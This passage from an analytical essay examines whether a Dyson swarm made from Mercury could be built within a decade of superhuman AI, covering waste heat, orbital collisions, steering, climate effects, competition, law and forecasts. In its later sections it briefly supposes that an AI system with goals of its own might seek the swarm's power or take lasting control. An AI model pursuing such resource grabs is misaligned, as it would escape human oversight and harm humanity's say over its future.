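The plan therefore doesn't break the second law, but the machines on Mercury would need almost perfect efficiency to avoid melting, a problem the commenter raised next. To use 10^24 watts at a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin, they could let only about four millionths of the power turn into heat on the planet. Large electrical transformers, which are among the most efficient machines people build, lose a few tenths of a percent, hundreds of times too much. The antennas that receive the power would have the same problem and, according to the essay on Mercury's heat, would become the hottest equipment.

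The corrected limit for mirrors is over a thousand times the heat that Mercury can radiate at 1,000 kelvin, so the planet overheats long before the disputed limit on focusing light matters.

### Refining the rock in orbit

Most of the 90 megajoules per kilogram goes into refining and losses, and little of that has to happen on Mercury. The builders could dig up rock, launch it raw and refine it in space, where there is plenty of room for radiators. Only the heat from digging, launching and receiving power would then stay on the planet.

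A more efficient launcher would also reduce the waste heat. The 9-megajoule column is based on a launcher that wastes as much energy as it gives the rock. Armstrong and Sandberg write that launchers with superconducting coils could in theory approach perfect efficiency, though they assume only 50 percent for launching probes to other galaxies. If a launcher on Mercury is 90 percent efficient and the antennas turn 85 percent of the microwaves into electricity, each kilogram leaves about 3 megajoules of heat behind. Ten years at 1,000 kelvin is then enough for collectors of about 106 grams per square metre, which makes the 100-gram film just possible.

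Today's superconductors, however, work only when very cold. Keeping a coil at 77 kelvin on a planet at 1,000 kelvin takes at least 12 joules of work for every joule of heat that leaks in, and all of that work ends up as heat on the surface. Launching raw rock also adds to the load. If half of the rock is useless, the launchers have to lift twice as much, which brings the limit back to about 53 grams.

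The heat from refining is much easier to shed in orbit. Refining enough rock for the 100-gram film over three years produces about 3.6 × 10^20 watts of heat. Radiating it away at 1,000 kelvin requires 6.4 × 10^15 square metres of radiator, which is 85 times Mercury's surface area but less than two millionths of the swarm's area.

Cooler factories need more radiating area to shed the same heat, so it makes sense for a project in a hurry to run its refineries hot. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) considers a swarm whose factories release the Sun's entire output at 255 kelvin, and gives the radiating area as that of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit. The Stefan–Boltzmann law requires between five and six times that area.

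### Heat pumps, coolant and bigger radiators

Refrigerators could do a lot to cool the machines if their hot side ran at 1,000 kelvin. The essay on Mercury's heat rejects them because the hot side would melt, which is true at 4,000 kelvin. To move a joule of heat from machines at 400 kelvin to a radiator at 1,000, an ideal heat pump needs 1.5 joules of work, so the radiator must emit 2.5 joules. But each square metre radiates 39 times as much at 1,000 kelvin as at 400, so the machines could produce about 16 times as much heat as they could without the pump, with the same radiator area. A real pump would gain less, but it would let fairly ordinary machines work on a planet with a red-hot surface.

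Bradbury's *Planetary Dismantlement* (1999) suggested putting the heat first into the planet, then into the departing material, and finally into radiators. If the heat spread evenly through Mercury, making the 100-gram film at 90 megajoules per kilogram would warm the planet by only about 230 degrees. But heat moves only about 25 metres into rock in ten years, and warming that layer by 500 degrees would store about as much heat as the surface radiates in four days. To use the rest of the planet, the builders would have to pump coolant through deep wells all over it.

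Material leaving the planet doesn't carry away much heat either. A kilogram of rock at 1,000 kelvin holds less than a megajoule more than the same rock when cold. Removing that heat hardly matters if the builders produce 90 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram, but it helps if they refine in orbit and produce only 3.

Larger radiators look more promising. Bradbury proposed growing diamond stalks from the ground to carry coolant up to radiators on top, with gaps left for the power beams. The essay suggests hanging the radiators from orbital rings, which are bands of fast-moving material around a planet that could hold up stationary platforms. A shell of radiators about 5,300 kilometres above the ground would have ten times Mercury's surface area. At a kilogram per square metre, its mass would be less than two millionths that of the 100-gram swarm.

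The main difficulty is carrying the heat up to the radiators. A kilogram of liquid metal releases at most about a megajoule as it cools by several hundred degrees. If the builders refine on the ground, at least 90 kilograms of coolant must go up and come back for every kilogram of material they launch. Refining in orbit reduces this to three kilograms, so the radiators work best when combined with orbital refining. Nobody has built a stalk or a ring of this kind, so a ten-year schedule would have to include inventing one.

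### Catching rock in flight and boiling it off

The builders could also keep most of the launch energy out of the planet. The essay describes a "sky scoop", a heavy metal cup on a long orbit that skims the surface. Machines on the ground throw rock a few hundred metres up, and the passing cup closes around it. Throwing rock 500 metres up takes less than 2 kilojoules per kilogram, about a five-thousandth of the energy for a full launch. The collision heats the cup, which can radiate the heat away in space.

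However, each kilogram of rock hits the cup at over 4 kilometres per second and releases about 9 megajoules, as much as two kilograms of TNT. Each catch slows the cup down, so something has to speed it up again. To supply the 100-gram film in ten years, the scoops would have to catch 1.3 billion tonnes of rock on Mercury every second. If each scoop held a million tonnes, that would take 1,300 catches a second. The essay leaves open how large a scoop must be to survive and how soon it could return.

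Heat might even help take the planet apart. At 97,000 kelvin, iron atoms would move at about 6 kilometres per second on average, which is faster than Mercury's escape velocity, so the planet would boil away into space. Leitl asked how anyone would catch the vapour. Bradbury proposed surrounding Mercury with thin surfaces on which the vapour could condense, and which would radiate the heat outwards. He estimated that diamond surfaces would form a sphere 20 million kilometres in radius. Its area would be about 5 × 10^21 square metres, larger than that of the one-tenth swarm.

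The essay also considers spinning Mercury apart with the pressure of sunlight. This would take over a decade even with all of the Sun's light and, like boiling the whole planet, would require the finished swarm.

### Why small asteroids are easier

For bodies of the same density, surface area grows with the square of the radius and the energy holding the body together grows with the fifth power, so the time needed to dismantle it at a given temperature grows with the cube. Under the essay's assumptions, dismantling Mercury at 1,000 kelvin would take 13,500 years. Ceres, with about a fifth of Mercury's radius, would take 15 years, and Psyche would take eight months.

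These times cover only the heat from lifting. If the builders also refined the rock on the surface, the asteroids would shed the heat slowly, because Ceres has about 4 percent of Mercury's radiating area. An asteroid's main advantage is its weak gravity. Throwing a kilogram off Ceres takes 0.13 megajoules, and off Psyche about 0.014, so machines can easily move the rock to refineries spread over a large volume of space. Leitl made a similar point in 1999, writing that an asteroid needs no launches because machines can move its material outwards and flatten it.

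Sandberg has come to prefer asteroids partly for this reason. In the discussion about mirrors, he wrote that waste heat is not trivial and could slow mining that is too concentrated, which favours mining at many sites across the asteroid belt. He was more worried about deciding how many machines of each kind to build at any given time.

Mining asteroids would avoid the heat problem, but shipments from the main belt take nearly a year, which is a problem for a ten-year project. The essay suggests starting on Mercury and switching to asteroids once the planet can't get any hotter. But the switch would come in roughly the last ten doublings, when there is no time for year-long shipments.

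### Lighter equipment and closer orbits

Another way to produce less heat is to lift less material, and a swarm closer to the Sun needs less. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) repeats the claim that a swarm made from Mercury could be ready in "a matter of decades". It estimates that capturing 1 percent of the Sun's output takes 0.7 percent of Mercury's mass, made into half-millimetre foil. At 1,000 kelvin and 90 megajoules per kilogram, lifting that much would take about 1,500 years. But the mass estimate fits a swarm at Mercury's distance, while the paper places its swarm at ten times the Sun's radius. A swarm there would need about a seventieth as much foil, which would take about 23 years to lift. A flat black sheet at that distance would reach around 1,500 kelvin, so the foil would have to be very heat-resistant.

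The same approach works for the one-tenth target. Foil that weighs 100 grams per square metre could use the pressure of sunlight to spiral inwards from Mercury without fuel, though it would take about two years to reach a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Moving closer to the Sun doesn't reduce the mass of generators and transmitters, because that depends on how much power they handle.

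The table compares the main parts of a swarm that turns a quarter of the captured light into electricity. It assumes that the builders refine the rock in orbit, waste none of it and leave 3 megajoules of heat on Mercury per kilogram.

| Part of the swarm | Mass | Time to lift it at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|
| 100-gram film at Mercury's distance | 4.2 × 10^20 kg | 9 years |
| 100-gram film at half that distance | 1.1 × 10^20 kg | 2.5 years |
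| Power equipment at 10 g per kilowatt | 9.5 × 10^19 kg | 2 years |
| Power equipment at 100 g per kilowatt | 9.5 × 10^20 kg | 21 years |
| Power equipment at 1 kg per kilowatt | 9.5 × 10^21 kg | 210 years |

If power equipment weighs 100 grams per kilowatt, about as much as the best turbines today, the project takes more than two decades even after all the savings from refining in orbit. To finish within one decade, the builders would need power equipment several times lighter, or radiators with several times Mercury's surface area, before the swarm reached its last few doublings.

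## Orbits, collisions and the sunlight that reaches the Earth

Even if Mercury supplies enough material for a swarm in ten years, the collectors have to avoid colliding with each other, and somebody has to use their power. Steering is hardest at the end of a fast project, when half of the collectors are less than three months old. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit can also block the Earth's sunlight.

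### Why orbits at the same distance cross

Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun. Any two of these planes meet along a line, so two circular orbits of the same size but different tilts always cross at two opposite points. At Mercury's distance, collectors travel at 48 kilometres per second, so two collectors on orbits at right angles would collide at 68 kilometres per second.

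The builders can avoid this by placing orbits with different tilts at different distances from the Sun. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) describes nested rings of collectors, each slightly larger and more tilted than the one inside it. Brian Lacki, an astronomer at Breakthrough Listen, which searches for alien technology, considers this the most likely layout for a swarm meant to last.

A ring of collectors with width w, packed edge to edge at a distance r from the Sun, has an area of 2πrw. Covering a tenth of the sky as seen from the Sun takes about 0.2r/w rings. If the rings are one collector width apart, they fill a shell 0.2r thick, whatever the width. At Mercury's distance that is about 12 million kilometres, so there is enough room. Collectors a kilometre wide would need about 12 million rings, and neighbouring rings would pass each other at about a centimetre per second.

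If collectors filled only a tenth of each ring, the shell would have to be ten times thicker, which is impractical. The builders would then have to put rings closer together or let orbits cross, timing the collectors on one orbit to pass through gaps in another. Lacki warns that crossing orbits require every collector to have working propulsion and navigation.

### Shading and the cost of tilted orbits

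Collectors also shade each other. If they are scattered evenly, the share of the sky they cover is 1 − e^(−a), where a is their total area divided by the area of the full sphere. Covering a tenth of the sky requires a = 0.105, or about 5 percent more collectors than if none overlapped. Covering nine-tenths requires more than two and a half times as many as if none overlapped.

Spreading collectors in every direction around the Sun takes a lot of energy, because Mercury's material starts out in Mercury's orbital plane. Turning a circular orbit there by 90 degrees with a single push requires a velocity change of 68 kilometres per second, which takes at least 2,300 megajoules per kilogram, compared with nine megajoules per kilogram to escape Mercury. A reflective film can instead use sunlight to tilt its orbit, by angling itself one way for half of each orbit and the other way for the rest,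 but this is slow.

The builders could save time by keeping the collectors in a band around Mercury's orbital plane. The table shows bands that cover a tenth of the sky in total, assuming evenly scattered collectors and a perfectly reflective film of 100 grams per square metre.

| Furthest angle from the plane | Sunlight blocked within the band | Extra collectors because of shading | Time for sunlight to tilt the outermost orbits |
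|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (whole sky) | 10% | 5% | 16 years |
| 30° | 20% | 12% | 5 years |
| 11.5° | 50% | 39% | 2 years |

Collectors that weigh 480 grams per square metre would take nearly five times as long. So a swarm built from Mercury within a decade would probably be a fairly narrow band, which would affect how much light reaches the Earth.

### How quickly collisions would destroy a swarm

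Lacki estimates how long a collector lasts, on average, before another one hits it. Leaving out a factor for the collectors' shape, his formula is

t = T/(2πF) × (h/r) × (v/u)

where T is the time an orbit takes and F is the share of the sky that the swarm covers. The thickness of the swarm is h, its distance from the Sun is r, the orbital speed is v and the typical speed between collectors is u. For random orbits in a thick shell, the last two fractions are about 1.

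A swarm on random orbits that covers the whole sky at the Earth's distance has a collision time of about two months. If it covers only a tenth of the sky, the collision time is ten times longer, or 19 months. Collision times are shorter closer to the Sun because orbits take less time. For the one-tenth swarm, the collision time falls to 140 days at Mercury's distance and 18 days at a tenth of the Earth's distance.

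The size of the collectors does not change the collision time if their total area stays the same, because smaller collectors are harder to hit but more numerous. Confining them to a band doesn't change it either. They cross paths at lower speeds but are packed more closely, and Lacki shows that the two effects cancel out. Arranging the collectors in orderly rings prevents collisions only while they hold that arrangement.

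The collision time describes only the start of the destruction, because each crash produces fragments that can hit other collectors. Lacki simulated this cascade by tracking the number of objects of each mass. Collisions remove large objects and add smaller ones, while dust gradually wears down whatever it hits. The fragments from the first high-speed crashes are too small to shatter a collector, but they blast out craters, and some of the pieces thrown from the craters are large enough to shatter one.

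He assumes that collectors are slightly tougher than today's satellites and break up when they collide at about 0.3 kilometres per second. He also estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive collisions much faster than 11 kilometres per second. If the collectors have satellite-like strength, the cascade destroys a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun in 2.3 days. *Dust to Dust* (2026), which builds on this work, concludes that a full swarm left on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

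The exact times are uncertain because Lacki assumes that the swarm is evenly mixed, every object is equally strong and the collision speed is constant. Thin films might also behave differently from satellites, since a grain could punch a small hole in a film and keep going. But his times would have to be wrong by a very large factor for random orbits to be safe.

Lacki wanted to know whether astronomers could find swarms whose builders had died out. Even if the builders left the rings in perfect order, the gravity of planets would slowly distort them. Jupiter, for example, can turn a steeply tilted circular orbit into a long ellipse that crosses many others. Lacki estimates that Jupiter's gravity would destroy an abandoned swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years, and that most abandoned swarms around stars would last no more than a few million.

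### Collisions during a ten-year project

Jupiter's gravity changes the collectors' orbits far too slowly to matter within a decade. The outcome depends on whether the builders can steer the collectors while their number keeps doubling. The table applies Lacki's formulas to a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun that doubles every 89 days, assuming random orbits and no steering.

| Time before completion | Share of the sky covered | Collision time | Time for a cascade to destroy the swarm |
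|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.002% | 1,900 years | 35 years |
| 2 years | 0.03% | 110 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 0.6% | 6.6 years | 44 days |
| At completion | 10% | 140 days | 2.6 days |

The builders could therefore recover from early mistakes. Three years before the end, they could lose track of many collectors and still have time to catch them. A year before the end, they would need reliable steering, and would have to keep it working while traffic grew 17-fold. They would also have to clear away debris themselves, because light near the Sun quickly pushes out only microscopic dust, whereas in low Earth orbit air resistance eventually removes fragments.

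### What steering requires

A collector that moves along its orbit one millimetre per second too fast is 95 kilometres out of place after a year. To correct the drift, it needs precise measurements of its position, predictions of its neighbours' paths and a means of propulsion.

Sunlight can push a film back on course without fuel. At Mercury's distance, it accelerates a 100-gram film by about 0.3 millimetres per second every second, so the film can correct a velocity error of one millimetre per second within seconds or minutes, depending on the direction. Lacki suggests that sunlight could also keep much heavier collectors on course against the pull of the planets. He also proposes that collectors passing close together could grab each other with tethers and swap momentum.

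The same force makes a broken collector dangerous. If a mirror of this weight gets stuck one degree away from directly facing the Sun, it drifts a kilometre off course in about four hours and 40 kilometres in a day. Heavier collectors drift more slowly but also take longer to correct.

If each collector covered one square kilometre, the finished swarm would have 4.2 million billion of them. During the last doubling, about 270 million new ones would enter service every second. If one in a million went out of control each year, there would be 130 failures per second. Collectors 100 kilometres across would reduce these numbers by a factor of 10,000, but somebody would have to build and control structures of that size.

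No central controller could manage this traffic, since a signal takes six and a half minutes to cross the swarm. Neighbouring collectors would have to coordinate their movements directly, and nearby tugs would have to remove broken ones. Superhuman AI could probably design the traffic rules and test them in simulations. It would be harder to predict how often the hardware would fail after a year of intense heat and radiation, and the builders would have little time to find out.

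### Using the power

The swarm can use its power on the spot or send it elsewhere. Computers attached to the collectors avoid transmission losses, and they need to send only data to each other or to the Earth. Refineries could also use concentrated sunlight without turning it into electricity.

Some power is lost at each step of beaming it to a distant user. The collector turns sunlight into electricity, a transmitter turns the electricity into microwaves or laser light, some of the beam misses the receiver, and the receiver loses more when it converts the rest back into electricity. If each of the three steps after the collector keeps 80 percent of the power, about half of the collector's electricity reaches the user.

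Beams also spread out over long distances. To catch about 84 percent of a beam, the receiver's diameter multiplied by the transmitter's has to be about 2.44λd, where λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. For 12-centimetre microwaves over the distance from the Sun to the Earth, the transmitter and receiver could each be 210 kilometres across. Over a million kilometres, 17 kilometres each would be enough. An infrared laser could cover the distance from the Sun to the Earth with a transmitter and receiver each 600 metres across, but it would need much more precise aiming.

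Most of the power would have to stay in space anyway. After the losses in the earlier example, the swarm would deliver about 4.8 × 10^24 watts, nearly 500 million times the 10^16 watts at which industry would overheat the Earth. Sending it all to Mercury would overheat that planet too.

The one-tenth target counts all the light that the collectors intercept. "Harvesting" should refer only to power that does useful work. Under that definition, power used where it is collected counts in full, beamed power counts only when it reaches a user, and light that a mirror reflects into empty space doesn't count.

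### How a swarm would change the Earth's climate

A swarm spread evenly inside the Earth's orbit and covering a tenth of the sky would block a tenth of the Earth's sunlight. At first, the Earth would absorb about 24 watts per square metre less than it does now. It would then cool until it radiated less heat to match. The formula that Balbi and Lingam use for waste heat also works in reverse:

ΔT = 288 × (0.9^(1/4) − 1) = −7.5°C

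This is a little more than the cooling during the last ice age. It could be an underestimate, because the formula leaves out the extra light that spreading ice would reflect. A large enough loss of sunlight could cover the whole planet in ice, and the formula can't show whether losing a tenth would be enough.

But the calculation also leaves out the swarm's own heat. The collectors can't store the energy they capture for long, so nearly all of it leaves as infrared radiation. If they release it evenly in all directions from inside the Earth's orbit, the Earth receives as much energy as before, but a tenth of it is now infrared. The Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight but absorbs almost all infrared, so the same formula gives about 3°C of warming. The ground would probably warm less, because the atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared high up.

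Whether the Earth cools therefore depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. Plants would get a tenth less light in either case. With a doubling time of 89 days, the loss of sunlight would stay below 1 percent until about ten months before completion.

The narrow band in the earlier table would be much worse. Mercury's orbital plane is tilted only seven degrees from the Earth's, so a band that reaches 11.5 degrees on either side would block half of the Earth's sunlight all year. If the swarm's infrared is ignored, the formula gives 46°C of cooling. The infrared would offset some of this cooling, but crops would still get only half as much light.

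### Leaving a gap for the Earth

A Dyson swarm could leave the Earth its sunlight and lose almost no energy, because the Earth intercepts so little of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, estimates that leaving a hole for the Earth would reduce the energy the swarm collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10^−10. The hole would have to be larger than this suggests, because the Sun is a disc in our sky, not a point. For the whole disc to stay visible from everywhere on the Earth's day side, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, and it would take up only 0.0014 percent of the full sphere's area.

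Statites could keep a strip empty all the way around the plane of the Earth's orbit, because they hover. The strip would take up only 0.7 percent of the sky, so the swarm could still cover over 99 percent. Orbiting collectors can't keep the strip clear, since every tilted orbit crosses that plane twice and an orbit without a tilt never leaves it.

The gap could instead follow the Earth. Whenever a flat collector passed between the Earth and the Sun, it could turn edge-on and block almost no light. At Mercury's distance, this would take up to about seven hours every 116 days, and most collectors in the band would need to do it far less often. Even in the narrow band, the swarm would lose less than 0.01 percent of its power this way. Collectors with bulky radiators or engines would need orbits timed to avoid passing between the Earth and the Sun.

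Peters avoids the shadow by placing his solar cells outside the Earth's orbit. He estimates that heat from the cells would warm the Earth by less than 3°C. But capturing a given share of the Sun's output at that distance takes 30 times as much collector area as at Mercury's distance. For a ten-year project, turning the collectors edge-on would take far fewer resources.

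## Whether anyone would build it, and what forecasters expect

Turning collectors edge-on would keep the Earth in sunlight and sacrifice almost nothing, but only a builder who cared about the Earth would do it. Even if engineers could finish a swarm within ten years, a government, company or AI system would have to want one, start early and keep going, with nobody able to stop it. Some writers expect competition to make this happen. But there are also reasons to wait, and a delay of a few years would be enough to miss a ten-year deadline.

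### The swarm as a prize

The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes the swarm as the second of three chances for a single actor to take lasting control of humanity's future, after control of the Earth and before settlement of the galaxy. It predicts that construction will start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI transforms the economy, and warns that a small lead could become unbeatable. In one example, a company or country spends $500 million on its first collectors. Four years later they have multiplied 80-fold, so a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to match them.

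On a ten-year schedule, the gap would be far wider. An industry that doubles every 89 days grows about 87,000-fold in four years, so the rival would need some $44 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. But a late starter can also catch up with better machines. If it begins a year late with a first shipment of the same size, but doubles every 70 days instead of every 89, it draws level less than five years after the leader began. If it doubles every 80 days, it draws level almost ten years after the leader began. A builder might therefore do better to spend another year on its designs than to launch the first factory that works.

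The post suggests that a leader could also shade its rivals by building closer to the Sun. For the one-tenth target, this threat is minor if both swarms are spread evenly around the Sun, because the outer swarm would lose only a tenth of its light. If both swarms were confined to a narrow band, the outer one could lose half.

A leader might also hide its project by pretending to mine asteroids, though the author is only about 20 percent sure this could work, and even then not for long. David T, the commenter who compared today's technology to a medieval blacksmith's, replied that a research effort larger than Apollo is "the opposite of discreet". A project on Mercury could not be hidden either, because at 1,000 kelvin the planet would give off more than 25 times as much heat as it does now.

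### If the contest ends on Earth

Kokotajlo agreed in the comments that swarms are "where the action is at", but he thought the author was focused on the wrong growth curve. Anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth, so rivals would already be racing to expand their whole economies. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century. He wrote that a one-year gap would be decisive, so rivals wouldn't allow one.

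Another commenter, apparently Tom Davidson of Forethought, guessed that growth on Earth could give one side a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. The author replied that a weaker power could still overtake the leader by investing in space instead. In the post, the author attributes about 70 percent of the long-term outcome to the contest on Earth and about 30 percent to the swarm.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that a country that dominated the solar system would dominate economically, but that it might need to be far ahead already to get there. The dispute therefore depends on whether there is a winner-takes-all effect in space. If a country with 60 percent of the world's output could seize over 90 percent of the resources in space, then space could make it dominant. Without that effect, space would only lock in a lead the country already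 had.

The Earth's heat limit supports one point in the post. After about nine doublings, a leader that stayed on Earth would have to stop growing while its rivals caught up, so a race that was still undecided would move into space. But if somebody wins before then, competition no longer gives the winner a reason to hurry. A country or an AI system without rivals could take a century to build its swarm. Competition is therefore a weaker argument for a ten-year project if the contest is likely to end on Earth.

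The race might also have only one serious competitor. A Forethought podcast (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether it could then lock rivals out of space. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* similarly says that, on Earth, even a small nation with a large head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, but only if the others didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

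### Would restraint hold?

Binder argues that no country can safely hold back from automating its industry. If one American state banned the robots, their builders would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring the technology. A two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year, and almost 300 times if it doubles every 89 days.

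This is a good argument about factories on Earth, which almost any country could host and which can make weapons or goods for sale as soon as they open. It is less convincing for a swarm, because few countries can send a factory to Mercury and other countries would see the launch. For the first year or two, a factory there would also make little except more machines.

But rivals couldn't ignore it for long. On the ten-year schedule that starts with one square kilometre of collector near Mercury, the project would take just over two years to intercept as much power as humanity now uses. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have to act before then, while it still looked small.

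### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets countries use space freely, but it forbids them to appropriate a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. The treaty does not specify whether a company may own what it mines. A 2015 US law allows US citizens to own what they mine, and the Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement led by the United States, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for an international system to govern mining, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the agreement.

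*3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that seizing power with a swarm is "completely legal" today, because each step has a precedent. The Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun and collects its energy. Investors have put tens of millions of dollars into asteroid mining companies such as AstroForge and Karman+. Japan and NASA met little protest when they kept the asteroid material that their Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions brought back.

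However, the two missions that set these precedents returned less than 130 grams in total, while a swarm could use up the top nine kilometres of Mercury. It is hard to see how anyone could remove a planet's whole surface without appropriating it, but no court has ruled on anything similar.

Governments could write new rules, but perhaps not in time. Negotiations on the UN's Law of the Sea Convention lasted from 1973 to 1982. If talks about Mercury began when superhuman AI arrived and took as long, they would end a year before the swarm was due. The country that launches the factory could delay the project much more easily by refusing permission for the flight. Its government would have a strong reason to refuse if the builders had no plan to keep the swarm from dimming sunlight on Earth.

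### Who would use so much power?

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That increase takes only three or four of the 41 doublings, so household demand would be met long before the swarm was finished.

Demand could even fall. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an economy in which automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to wealthy owners who already have nearly everything they want. Companies that sell to households would then have little reason to expand.

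Computing could use the rest. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AI systems became equally efficient, the 4.8 × 10^24 watts that the swarm delivers in our earlier example could run about 30 trillion such systems for every person alive. Somebody would have to want that many minds, or want the power for war or for launching spacecraft to other stars. An ordinary company would find the swarm hard to justify, but a government afraid of its rivals might want it even without customers, and so might an AI system with goals of its own.

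### Reasons to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo, who founded the Project, and his colleagues present the delay as a plan, not a prediction. It would give researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

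*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan and reports that even this slowdown involves economic growth "roughly doubling every year". If this means that the economy itself doubles yearly, 41 doublings would still take 41 years. The deal would move the deadline from 2040 to 2050, but it wouldn't refute the decade claim, because the decade starts when superhuman AI arrives. To prevent a ten-year swarm, an agreement would have to keep restraining industry after superintelligence existed.

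Commenters on the plan disagree about whether it would hold even until then. One warned that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. Another called this overstated, because the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress. The first commenter wanted much stricter secrecy, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone then asked how such a deal could survive once both governments knew of the algorithm and could run it in secret.

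Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges AI could bring, alongside new weapons of mass destruction. The post's author wants cautious rules for asteroid mining and self-replicating machines well before anyone starts building a swarm, partly because the rules for swarms will probably develop from them.

Some people would also object to losing Mercury. Its surface preserves a record of impacts going back about four billion years, and no spacecraft has made a soft landing there. The builders could spare the planet by using asteroids, which both Sandberg and the post's author prefer. But shipping material from the main belt takes too long for a ten-year project, so protecting Mercury would probably mean missing the deadline.

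### What Metaculus forecasters expect

On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) posted the question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can do with their minds. On 9 November 2025, the forecast from 46 people was a 0.3 percent chance.

Twenty-eight forecasters answered a companion question, "Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?" Their central estimate was 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a range from 243,000 to 967,000. This is an average of 48 trillion watts (range 28 to 110 trillion), compared with about 20 trillion today. On another question, 40 forecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance that another spacecraft would be farther from Earth than Voyager 1 by then.

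The swarm forecast is strikingly low, especially since starting construction is much easier than capturing a tenth of the Sun's output. But it doesn't directly test the decade claim, because it covers the five years after AGI, while the claim covers the ten years after superhuman AI. If superhuman AI came three years after AGI, the forecast would cover only the first two of those ten years. Even if both arrived together, builders could spend the first five years inventing the factories, before starting on the swarm, and still finish by year ten if their industry then doubled every 45 days.

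The energy forecast is about 2.4 times present use. Binder's calculation for an economy that starts from today's factories gives almost the same increase after five years, so someone could accept the forecast and still expect an industrial explosion.

The forecast is also limited by its small sample of 46 volunteers. Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1 percent, and its headline figure is roughly a median, so the result could have been the same if 15 of the 46 had put the chance at 10 percent. Most of them thought it very unlikely that construction would start within five years of AGI, but the forecast doesn't indicate whether they doubted the technology or doubted that anyone would choose to build it.

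### Where individual forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* gives his median date for superintelligence as 2029, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of a long plateau. In a separate update, the AI Futures Project moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that its company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. If they are right, any swarm would come later, but it could still be built within ten years of AGI's arrival.

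People who agree about AI can still disagree about its effect on economic growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, an older debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance that growth would become explosive once AI automated most human tasks, while Matt Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. But even the explosive growth they debated is much slower than a ten-year swarm requires. Epoch AI mentions arguments that advanced AI could raise world economic growth above 30 percent a year. At exactly 30 percent, 41 doublings would take 108 years.

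Kokotajlo expects much faster growth than that. In an online exchange, he wrote that building a swarm in eight years would break no known law of physics, and that less than a year seemed plausible with mature technology. That depends on how fast nanobots, microscopic machines that copy themselves, can double in number. A reader put 80 percent on physics ruling out fast enough nanobots, but later admitted underestimating what they could do. Kokotajlo conceded that getting rid of the heat was a tricky problem, "though perhaps not insoluble".

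The post's author expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years from the start of construction. If construction began with one square kilometre of collector, the doubling time would be about four and a half to 13 months, whereas Kokotajlo's four-year estimate for Mercury assumes a doubling time of one month. The author calls the 20-to-60-year range a subjective opinion, and it comes largely from an unpublished model based on Armstrong and Sandberg's paper. In the comments, the author suggested that turning asteroid material into collectors might take only days or weeks, and that a shortage of some rare material, perhaps for onboard computers, was more likely to limit the pace.

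Cotra's forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft depends more on how quickly superhuman AI can invent things. She told Wiblin that there is "a pretty good chance" the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's does from the hunter-gatherer era. Her estimate assumes that AI automates all intellectual activity.

A commenter who had spent a lot of time in industrial settings thought such forecasts underestimate how hard ordinary factory work is. He wrote that even folding sheet metal is very hard for machine learning, and that he expected a robotics company founded now to take until 2040 to mature. The usual reply is that AI good enough to automate AI research will soon run robots well too. Cotra expects this, while Lee doubts it, in their debate over self-sufficient AI.

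These forecasts include much less discussion of whether anyone would choose to build a swarm. In the exchange about an eight-year timeline, Kokotajlo wrote that a swarm wouldn't cost a large share of GDP, because exponential growth can start small, and that governments probably wouldn't have much say. Yet the plan he now recommends depends on two governments acting together before superintelligence exists.
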